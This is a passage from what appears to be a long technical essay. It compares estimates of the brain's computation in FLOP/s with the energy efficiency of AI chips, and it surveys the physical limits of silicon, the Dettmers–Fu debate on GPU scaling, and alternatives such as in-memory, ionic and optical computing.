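Byrnes objects to the multiplication. As he reads it, Dettmers counts one operation for every combination of a synapse, a branch and two moments in time, although each synapse sits on one branch and doesn't interact directly with the others. Influences from distant synapses could be added up branch by branch, so the operations for synapses and branches should be added, not multiplied. A model can also keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it, instead of comparing five past moments of one thing with five of another. And most synapses have received nothing for the past few hundred milliseconds, which reduces the count by about another factor of ten. Overall, Byrnes finds the estimate about 50,000 times too high. Dividing by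 that would give 2 × 10^16, which is within Carlsmith's range, but Byrnes asks readers not to take this as his own estimate and defers to Carlsmith.

In Carlsmith's arithmetic for dendrites, most of the computation is adding up inputs. A neuron model that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function, which takes 10 FLOP, uses 1,010 FLOP in total. If the inputs first pass through ten branches, each with its own function, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. But if the model has to recompute each branch every millisecond, even when no input arrives, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could raise the total a hundredfold or a thousandfold over a budget based on spikes.

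On the processes Dettmers left out, Byrnes argues that building brain-inspired AGI is far easier than understanding the brain, because a machine only has to reproduce what the brain's chemistry accomplishes. Its builders can ignore any chemistry that only keeps the cell alive or does something a line of code could do. He calls this an intuition, not a rigorous argument. In December 2025 he added a note to the post saying he no longer stood by many details of its opening, which he had written as a newcomer to neuroscience, but was more confident than ever in his criticism of the 10^21 figure.

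The best experimental support for a high estimate came from a study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, how a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron would respond to random inputs. This took a network seven layers deep, with 128 channels in each layer. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty came from a specific and fairly well understood mechanism in the dendrites.

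Carlsmith calculates that the deep network needs close to 10 million multiply-and-add steps to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, even higher than Dettmers's estimate. Carlsmith treats the result as a real sign that neurons may have hidden complexity, but not as strong evidence on its own. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network could probably match the neuron, and they were trying to reproduce the exact timing of every spike, which the brain may not need.

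Predicting what a system does can take more computation than the system itself can perform. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Thermodynamics also casts doubt on treating 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s as the brain's own computing speed. A 20-watt brain running at that speed would have about 10^-20 joules for each operation, enough to erase three bits at the Landauer limit, while a single 8-bit operation erases at least eight. The figure makes more sense as the computation needed to imitate neurons on a computer than as the amount of work they do.

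Beniaguev and colleagues proposed an experiment that would go a long way towards settling this. If a cortical neuron is as capable as a seven-layer network, researchers should be able to teach a single living neuron a task that such networks learn, for instance telling handwritten digits apart. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

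Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept the high estimates, putting the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. That includes about three orders of magnitude for the complexity of neurons, based on Beniaguev's result, and about two more for how often neurons decide whether to fire. Without those additions their estimate would be 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's middle figure, so almost all of the disagreement is over those five orders of magnitude. They give an 80% chance that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much, and say it may need much less than the brain because engineers face fewer constraints than evolution did.

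### Estimates since 2025

The newer publications haven't narrowed the range much, and several of them borrow from Carlsmith. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises the same number by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient and a machine will need more. The result is 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, give or take two orders of magnitude. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, as a convenient unit and doesn't claim that this much computation would reproduce a mind. The agreement among these figures therefore adds little evidence.

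*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a more independent estimate of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second. That firing rate is a theoretical maximum, calculated as the inverse of the short pause a neuron needs after every spike. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 firing a second, the same formula gives about 10^13 to 10^15. The paper also gives an estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 based on storage capacity.

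People who want to emulate a brain, meaning to copy a particular one in detail, have always worked with larger numbers, though an AGI would not have to be such a copy. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation. AI Impacts reports that it would take 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s at the levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the roadmap's full range at 10^15 to 10^30. This range of fifteen orders of magnitude reflects how little is known about which details matter for a faithful copy.

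### The size of the gap

Forethought puts current AI chips at 10^13 FLOP/J, so they could do 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts. The efficiency gap is the brain's FLOP/s divided by that number. The last column of the table gives the same ratio for the supercomputer Frontier, which does about 5 × 10^10 FLOP/J on 64-bit numbers.

| Brain (FLOP/s) | Where the figure comes from | Power an AI chip would need | Gap with an AI chip | Gap with Frontier |
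|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 1 watt | Chip 20 times better | 10 |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough, for Carlsmith | 100 watts | 5 | 1,000 |
| 10^16 | Central value in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 1,000 watts | 50 | 10,000 |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's main range | 10 kilowatts | 500 | 100,000 |
| 10^18 | Simplest of the three emulations | 100 kilowatts | 5,000 | 1 million |
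| 10^20 | Low end for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10 megawatts | 500,000 | 100 million |
| 10^21 | Dettmers | 100 megawatts | 5 million | 1 billion |

Chips released in 2026 do somewhat better than 10^13 operations per joule. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has an announced peak of 5 × 10^16 operations a second on 4-bit numbers. If it draws about 2,000 watts, it does 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, which shrinks every gap in the fourth column by a factor of 2.5. But Carlsmith thinks a synapse requires 8 bits, so 10^13 is the fairer figure to use.

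By the table's figures, an efficiency gap of "thousands to millions" between the brain and an AI chip requires a brain that does 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's main range lies entirely below this. Its top end gives a gap of 500 and its middle a gap of 5, and if the brain's work needs less than 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, chips are already more efficient than the brain. Premise 2 could still be true, but only if a good model of the brain has to update every synapse every millisecond, run something like a deep network for each neuron, or include some process that neuroscientists now leave out.

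The Frontier column may explain why the claim is so common. Comparing the brain with a supercomputer gives gaps of a thousand to a million for ordinary estimates of brain computation, between 10^15 and 10^18. The gap of a million in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* matches this column's figure at 10^18. But a machine built for 64-bit arithmetic is a poor stand-in for the hardware that runs AI, and synapses don't store 64-bit numbers.

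The limit method also caps the efficiency gaps in the table. A brain at its ceiling of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be 35 million times as efficient as an AI chip. A trillionfold gap like Krauss's therefore cannot describe today's chips unless imitating a brain takes far more operations than the brain could perform.

### Memory and moving data

The table counts only arithmetic, which favors chips. A chip reaches its peak FLOP/J when the numbers it needs are already close to the circuits that use them. Brains keep their memory in the synapses, where the computing happens, and use most of their 20 watts for signalling. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites an estimate that neurons use about 95% of their energy for communication and only the rest for anything like a chip's multiplying and adding. Carlsmith deliberately assumed that memory and bandwidth would be adequate, but he notes that in practice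 they often limit AI programs and brain simulations. When Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, he could not store its synaptic weights, about 10,000 terabytes, so he regenerated the wiring at every time step.

At 5 bits each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. If an AI accelerator carries 300 gigabytes of fast memory, 200 to 2,000 accelerators would be needed just to hold the weights. At 1,000 watts each, they could draw 200 kilowatts to 2 megawatts, or 10,000 to 100,000 times a brain's power, even if the arithmetic needs only 100 watts.

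But those chips would be almost idle. Two hundred of them can do 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for 2,000 brains at 10^15 each. AI companies deal with this by serving many users at once from one stored copy of a model, so the users share the same memory. Brains can't share memory this way because each has to store its own weights. Machines that each kept learning from their own experience would also lose this saving, because their weights would diverge and each would need its own storage.

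Fetching the weights also takes energy. The fast memory next to the chip in an AI accelerator typically uses 4 picojoules (4 × 10^-12 joules) to read one bit. Fetching an 8-bit weight then takes 3.2 × 10^-11 joules, about 300 times as much as the FLOP that uses it. If a program had to fetch a weight for each of the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that arrive at synapses every second, fetching alone would use between 320 watts and 32 kilowatts, which is 16 to 1,600 times the power of a brain. Sharing helps less here, because copies of the same model can use a weight together only if they need it at the same moment, and a synapse that receives at most one spike a second is rarely active in two copies at once.

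The communication method suggests a similar gap. Its estimate of 10^16 to a few times 10^17 FLOP/s corresponds to a factor of somewhere between 50 and 2,000 on an AI chip. Counting data movement therefore makes a gap in the low thousands believable without exotic assumptions about neurons, though a gap of a million would still need them. Most of what data movement adds to the gap comes from the number of weights and how often the program reads them, so the gap would be smaller for a machine that used fewer weights than a brain has synapses, or that read each one less often from distant memory.

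## How much more efficient conventional chips can become

Premise 4 is that ordinary chip engineering cannot close the gap. Whether that is true depends on how a chip uses energy. Little of the energy goes into arithmetic. A chip also uses energy to charge the wires that carry numbers between its transistors and to fetch those numbers from memory. Engineers have found this energy much harder to reduce than the energy needed to switch a transistor.

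### Where the energy goes

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collected typical figures for energy use in a modern processor. Most of the figures are per bit, so multiplying them by 16 gives the energy needed to handle one 16-bit number.

| Step | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One operation on 16-bit numbers | 0.15 | 1 |
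| Sending a 16-bit number across the chip | 9.6 | 64 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from separate memory chips | 80 | 530 |

Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, does 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule at its peak, or about 0.7 picojoules per operation. Arithmetic accounts for about a fifth of that energy. The total is less than the energy needed to move a number across the chip once, because designers keep most numbers close to the arithmetic circuits and use each one many times after fetching it.

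Wires came to dominate chips' energy use because making transistors smaller saves energy, but making wires thinner saves very little. The power a transistor uses falls with the square of its width. A wire's energy use depends on its capacitance, the charge needed to bring it to a given voltage, and capacitance per centimetre hardly changes as wires get thinner. It stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022, and the industry's roadmap projects no fall over the following 15 years. Meanwhile, the wiring on a single chip grew to kilometres. At 0.7 volts, moving all 16 bits of a number one millimetre can take five times as much energy as computing with it, and an H100 chip is nearly 30 millimetres across.

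General-purpose processors waste even more. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy gives figures of 3.7 units of energy for a 32-bit multiplication, 1,300 to 2,600 for an off-chip memory read, and 20 to 40 for the control work behind each instruction. AI chips save most of the control energy by applying one instruction to many multipliers at once, but they cannot avoid the memory reads in the same way.

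### Why the voltage stopped falling

The energy needed to charge a wire or a transistor rises with the square of the voltage, so for decades chipmakers could easily save energy by lowering the voltage. Chips ran on 5 volts in the 1980s and about 1 volt by the mid-2000s, which alone cut the energy of each switch 25-fold. Today's chips run on roughly 0.7 volts, so lower voltage has only halved that energy again in the two decades since.

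The obstacle is heat. A transistor turns off when the voltage on its gate puts up an energy barrier that electrons cannot climb. Above absolute zero, however, electrons have a spread of energies, and a few always get over. That spread determines how sharply the barrier can cut the current:

voltage per tenfold cut in current = (kT / e) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at room temperature

Here kT is the thermal energy that also appears in the Landauer limit, and e is the charge of an electron. A transistor that must pass 10,000 times as much current when on as when off therefore needs a voltage swing of at least 240 millivolts. Better manufacturing can bring a transistor closer to 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, but only a colder chip or a different kind of switch can go below that. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor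 turns on, or the chip slows down. Each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold lets ten times as much current leak through transistors that are supposed to be off.

Leakage was becoming a serious problem in the 2000s. At 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts when idle. Chipmakers cut leakage by a factor of more than 10,000 by adopting the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon. The 60-millivolt limit still applies to FinFETs.

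In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage its "on" current is only about four times its "off" current, and Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could build complex logic that way. Other analyses find that a circuit uses the least energy at around 0.2 volts, because below that the extra leakage outweighs the savings. One estimate for practical processors is 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to limit leakage and 0.3 to drive enough current. The industry's roadmap projects 0.6 volts, with the spacing between transistor gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The lower voltage and shorter wires would cut wire energy by a factor of about 1.7. If the roadmap is right, most further gains will have to come from switching fewer transistors and moving less data per operation.

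### What the gains so far have come from

The doubling of efficiency that Koomey measured slowed after 2000 to once every 2.7 years for computers in general. AI chips have improved faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the leading ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracks Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s through 2025, treating each number format separately. Speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while power use doubled only about every 15 years, so operations per joule must have doubled in less than two years.

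Those averages include both steady progress and gains that chipmakers can make only once. The biggest single jump came from a better design, Nvidia's V100 of 2017. By Nvidia's specifications, the V100 did 1.25 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, up from 2.1 × 10^13 for its predecessor, the company's 2016 flagship, and both chips used 300 watts. Most of that sixfold gain came from the V100's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step.

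Using shorter numbers has also made chips more efficient. The circuitry in a multiplier grows with the square of the number's length, so going from 16 bits to 4 could in principle cut it by a factor of 16. Real chips save less, because control circuits and wires do not shrink in proportion. Nvidia's 2024 generation, Blackwell, peaks at about 10^16 operations a second on 4-bit numbers and a quarter as many on 16-bit numbers. "Huang's law", a popular summary of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, includes the gains from shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement, and they think it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter.

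The remaining gains, from smaller transistors and general refinement, come more slowly. Between the V100 and the H100 five years later, the number of transistors rose fourfold and 16-bit speed about eightfold, so each transistor did twice as much work. Power also rose, from 300 to 700 watts, so the H100 was about 3.4 times as efficient. Blackwell performs roughly 2.2 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, making it 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. Over the seven years from the V100 to Blackwell, efficiency in this fixed format grew by about 27% a year. Epoch AI's hardware database shows a similar trend for speed, with raw operations per second rising about 20% a year, not counting the gains from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats.

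### The ceiling for ordinary silicon

The most explicit estimate of how far this can go is the model by Ho and colleagues. It adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

They gave each input a range, from today's practice or the roadmap at one end to an optimistic limit at the other:

- N, the number of transistors switched per 4-bit operation, runs from 30 to 3,000. A minimal 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any moment. The upper figure allows for control circuits, since a real H100 uses around ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would. Each switch charges one wire.
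- Q, the energy of one switch, runs from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because a transistor that stored a bit with less energy would make too many errors.
- C, the capacitance of the wire, runs from today's value down to a tenth of it.
- L, the length of wire per switch, runs from 190 nanometres down to 12.5.
- V, the voltage, runs from 0.6 volts down to 0.1.

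They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The results centred on 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Converted to 16-bit operations by the square rule, that is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They estimated a 50% chance that progress stops before that point.

The published wire ranges match what you get by multiplying by V once, although the formula uses V². Squaring V raises the middle of the wire range about fourfold. The headline figure comes from the simulation, which may not contain this error. If it does, correcting it would raise the ceiling by at most a factor of four.

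The model raises its efficiency ceiling by counting only the wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaving out data movement to and from memory, which uses most of the energy in practice. Ho and colleagues also lower the ceiling by excluding every design that departs from ordinary digital silicon, including chips that compute inside their memory, analog and optical chips, carbon nanotubes, and reversible circuits.

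The square rule also overstates the H100's efficiency. Under that rule, the H100 performs the equivalent of 2.2 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, while Blackwell, a later chip, actually performs about 9 × 10^12. Even Rubin, at an estimated 2.5 × 10^13 actual 4-bit operations per joule, is almost 190 times below the ceiling. Two generations of new chips have therefore achieved very little of the improvement that the 2023 estimate allowed.

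Forethought's 2025 estimate of about two orders of magnitude in efficiency gains within the current paradigm comes from the same model, so it is not independent. Reaching Forethought's Landauer ceiling would take about four more orders of magnitude, which it attributes to technologies beyond the current paradigm.

If today's AI chips do 10^13 FLOP/J, a brain a thousand times more efficient does 10^16, and one a million times more efficient does 10^19. Those gaps assume 8-bit numbers, for which the square rule gives a central ceiling of 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, below both figures for the brain.

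| Ceiling | FLOP/J | Shortfall if the gap is a thousand | Shortfall if the gap is a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation low | 2.3 × 10^14 | 43 | 43,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8.5 | 8,500 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation high | 5.9 × 10^15 | 1.7 | 1,700 |
| Forethought, current paradigm | 2 × 10^15 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Forethought, near the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^19 | None | None |

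Premise 4 is therefore true of a millionfold gap, unless the model is badly wrong. It is probably also true of a thousandfold gap, although the model's central estimate of the ceiling falls short of that by less than a factor of ten, and silicon has roughly a one-in-ten chance of closing the gap under the model. The premise is probably false for gaps below about a hundredfold, including the fivefold gap that corresponds to Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would close that fivefold gap in about five years and reach the central estimate of the ceiling in about 14.

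The price of computation can fall further than its energy use. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $3,000, so chipmakers could cut its price a great deal before electricity became the main expense. *GATE* uses the 4-bit ceiling to estimate that computation per dollar can reach at most 100,000 times today's level, but it assumes electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* reports an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra that the price of computation would level off at about a millionth of its 2020 value.

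### Dettmers's case that chips are finished

Dettmers, now at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the limit is much closer than that. His research on 4-bit numbers was incorporated into Blackwell's design. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, drops the quantum computers of his 2020 forecast and bases its argument on computer memory.

He says useful computation takes two steps: bringing distant information together and then transforming it there. Smaller transistors keep making the second step more efficient, but the resources needed for the first grow with the square of the distance. A processor's first-level and third-level caches, which are small memories built into the chip, use the same technology, but the third-level cache is much slower because it is larger and farther from the circuits that need it. For this reason, memory has taken up a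 growing share of chip area, and the arithmetic circuits now take up a trivial amount by comparison. He writes that a manufacturer could easily put 10^19 FLOP/s on a chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to use it. He regards the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as close to the physical optimum for combining the two steps, so he doesn't expect a better design to solve the problem.

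He then argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that the improvements since then can each be made only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, a unit that moves data without interrupting other work, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. His research on number formats convinced him that any further change to them would improve either speed or memory use and worsen the other. He expects improvements in how chips are connected within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

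The last step concerns scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more computation. Steady improvement takes exponentially growing resources. For years GPUs also improved exponentially, so developers' costs grew only gradually. With GPUs stalled, those costs have to grow exponentially, and he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before it became physically infeasible. In his view, a superintelligent machine would not help, because chips have too little room left to improve. He also requires an AGI to do physical work, and he expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world costs too much to collect.

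### Fu's reply and the chips released since

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered within days. He leads the team at the cloud company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each calculation on a GPU. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he points out that leading training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 4's, used only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and that models in use often reach less than 10%. Better kernels and training with 4-bit numbers could put much of the unused capacity to work. He also calls models a lagging indicator, because those on the market in late 2025 had been trained on older hardware and nobody had yet seen what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips would produce.

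Using the chips fully would increase their output by at most a factor of five in training and somewhat more than ten in daily use, but it would not raise their peak efficiency. A chip running at 20% of its peak speed typically draws far more than 20% of its peak power, so the efficiency gap between chips and brains is currently wider than peak figures suggest. Fu's improvements would narrow the gap towards those figures.

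Some of the idle capacity also comes from the memory problem Dettmers describes. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* puts the imbalance between arithmetic and memory traffic in GPUs at a thousand to one, so a company needs about a thousand simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers emphasised this separation of memory from processing, and Fu replied that AI agents could already write GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss" of programming. If so, the labour needed to improve utilisation is getting cheaper.

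The chips released since then don't support the claim that GPUs stopped improving. Rubin's peak speed is five times Blackwell's, and it does nearly three times as many operations per joule. Both comparisons use 4-bit numbers, so the gain doesn't come from lower precision, the one-off improvement Dettmers thought was the last. Performance per dollar has also risen, by 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). Almost all of that increase came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Dettmers could fairly call part of that jump a one-off, since Blackwell introduced 4-bit arithmetic.

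His point about memory holds up better. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, while chip prices doubled every five years. Arithmetic per dollar therefore doubled about every two years, and memory bandwidth per dollar only about every ten. Programs that spend their time waiting for data have gained little from the faster arithmetic.

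The deadline for scaling falls between December 2026 and December 2027, a period that has only begun. Epoch AI's trend lines show no stall so far. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. This fits Dettmers's description of progress as linear gains from exponentially growing computation, but the rise has become steeper.

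### Is the brain itself near the limit?

Writers on AI risk have argued over a related question, which is how much more energy-efficient than the brain physics allows a computer to be. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If a brain did 10^15 FLOP/s and erased 10 bits per operation, it would erase 10^16 bits a second. At the Landauer limit, its 20 watts could erase about 700,000 times as many.

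Jacob Cannell, in a long essay on the brain's efficiency, replied that the Landauer limit is the wrong benchmark because a bit at that energy comes out wrong half the time. A reliable bit takes about one electronvolt, some 50 times more. He also treats a synapse as an analog device that multiplies by letting charged particles through, and calculates that 8-bit precision takes around 100,000 particles and 6,000 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 such operations a second, the brain's synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt. Sending signals along its billion metres of wiring takes about another watt. By this estimate, a brain that uses 10 watts or so is within about one order of magnitude of the best that any comparable machine could do.

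*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply posted online, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit and must lose only the Landauer minimum. Multiplication need not be analog, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit need not use energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. On this view, the difficulties Cannell described come from present engineering, not thermodynamics.

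Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase, and conceded that he should say so each time. He accepted that reversible machines could do better but noted that almost nobody was working on them. This left the two sides close to agreement on the physics. His view of conventional chips also fits the model by Ho and colleagues. A chip at their central estimate of the ceiling would do about 2.4 × 10^16 8-bit FLOP/s on 20 watts, only 24 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the brain. Gaining the full six orders of magnitude would require a different kind of computer.

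Cannell took the brain's efficiency as evidence against a long delay, though it is more often used to argue for one. If 20 watts can't support much more than 10^15 operations a second, he reasoned, the brain doesn't perform many more than that, and a single GPU of 2021 already came close. Memory was the tighter constraint, but he reckoned that a thousand GPUs could hold a brain-sized network and run a thousand copies of it at once. Each copy would use roughly a kilowatt, far more than the brain's 20 watts, but he estimated that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they run on, so the extra electricity hardly mattered. Developers still lacked knowledge of the brain's algorithms, and he thought that with it they could train such a system in about a month for around a million dollars.

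The same reasoning made him doubt that an AI could leap far beyond humans, since hardware would have little room left to improve once it matched the brain. In his exchange with the critics, he expected fast but continuous progress that would culminate around 2048, almost ninety years before Krauss's date for a computer as efficient as a brain. He also thought the supply of chips would slow progress, because Nvidia was then making fewer than a million high-end GPUs a year. By November 2026, one data centre in Memphis had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

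## Computers built on other physical effects

Ordinary silicon will probably level off at around 10^15 FLOP/J, while the Landauer limit for a computer that erases data as it runs is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. According to Premise 5, only new physics or new biotechnology can get computers into the range between these figures. The non-living candidates are chips that calculate inside their memory, chips that compute with light or heat noise, circuits that recover the energy of their signals, very cold circuits and quantum computers.

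Their developers often report gains of a hundredfold or a thousandfold over a GPU. Such a figure means little until the reader knows how much of the computer's work it covers. At its peak, an H100 spends about a fifth of its energy on arithmetic. If a new device did that arithmetic for nothing, the chip would still use 80 of every 100 joules, so the saving would be a factor of 100/80 = 1.25. The general formula is:

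overall gain = 1 / (1 − p + p/g)

Here p is the share of the machine's energy used by the work that the new device takes over, and g is the factor by which the device cuts the energy for that work. With p = 0.2, a device with g = 100 gives an overall gain of 1.247, and one that used no energy at all would give 1.25. A thousandfold gain for the whole machine requires a device that takes over work using at least 99.9% of the energy.

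Arithmetic's share of the energy can be much smaller than a fifth. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the computer reads all 14 gigabytes, which takes 2.24 joules at 20 picojoules per bit. Using each weight once takes about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP, or 0.01 joules on an H100, so eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save less than half a percent. If a thousand users shared each reading of the weights, however, the energy for reading memory would fall to about 0.002 joules per token and arithmetic would use more energy than memory, so the value of a device that does arithmetic more efficiently depends on how it is run.

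### Calculating inside the memory

An analog in-memory chip computes without fetching the weights. It stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. A circuit applies a voltage that represents the input, and by Ohm's law the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance, so the cell does the multiplication. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up to a weighted sum. The drawback is that other circuits have to turn digital inputs into voltages or pulses and turn the currents back into digital numbers.

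*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes a device that IBM and the memory maker Micron built this way. They bonded a logic chip onto a wafer of flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, and set each cell to one of 16 conductance levels. The device did 4.2 × 10^12 operations per joule, with 8-bit inputs and errors about as large as those from 3-bit weights. That figure covers only the matrix multiplication. Nvidia's Blackwell does roughly twice as many 4-bit operations per joule at its peak, although it benefits from a newer manufacturing process. When the team ran an image-recognition network, the flash device did the multiplications and ordinary software did everything else. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 96.0% on a test with ten categories and from 79.8% to 76.6% on one with a hundred.

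The device's main advance is its capacity of 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, compared with 66,000 for an earlier chip that used phase-change memory. A model with 10^12 weights, about the size of a leading one, would need roughly three silicon wafers instead of more than two hundred. However, only one of the 48 memory layers calculates at a time, so most of the stored weights are idle.

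The most efficient chip in the team's comparison, a fully digital one from 2026, calculates inside ordinary on-chip memory and performs 63 × 10^12 operations per joule at 8 bits. The title of the paper describing it gives a figure about seven times higher, 444 × 10^12. The chip holds only 128,000 weights, and the lower figure excludes the energy needed to keep replacing them.

Whether such gains reach the whole system depends on the task. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) reports that they carry over well when a language model reads a prompt, because arithmetic limits that stage. They shrink when the model writes its answer, because memory traffic becomes the main limit. AI agents read long contexts repeatedly, which makes arithmetic a larger part of their workload.

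*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) takes the idea further by proposing hardware that can run only one model, with the trained weights built permanently into an analog physical system. Giving up programmability might improve energy efficiency by orders of magnitude. But updating the model would require replacing the hardware, a serious drawback while developers release new models every few months.

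Neuromorphic chips also keep memory beside the arithmetic, and many of them, like the brain, use energy mainly when a spike arrives. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Intel's Hala Point as the largest, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, about a seventy-fifth of the number in a human brain. IBM's NorthPole, which does not use spikes but places memory next to its arithmetic circuits, is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at image tasks, where the networks, unlike large language models, are small enough to stay on the chip. Both machines are digital and use ordinary transistors, so their gains count against premise 4 more than they support premise 5.

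Ionic devices are a more radical departure because they compute with charged atoms moving through fluids or solids, as neurons do, instead of with electrons. One type works like a tiny rechargeable battery, in which ions enter a material and change its conductance, and the change remains as a memory. *Knowledge gaps for neuromorphic ionic computing* (Aluru, Darling and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Science*, identifies three attractions: ions can store and process information in the same place, different kinds of ion can carry separate signals, and the connections can run in three dimensions. The review is mostly about what researchers don't yet know, including how ions move through such devices, where the energy goes, which materials to use and how to build the devices in large numbers. It calls for new theory as well as new fabrication methods. Ionic computing is therefore further from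 a product than any other kind of in-memory chip.

### Computing with light

Once light is inside the chip, it can do a matrix multiplication with almost no additional energy. Modulators encode the inputs in the brightness or phase of laser beams. The beams travel through channels in the silicon, where beam splitters and phase shifters make them interfere, and detectors read the results. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works for any matrix because every matrix factors into two steps that only mix the beams and one that rescales them, and optical parts can do all three.

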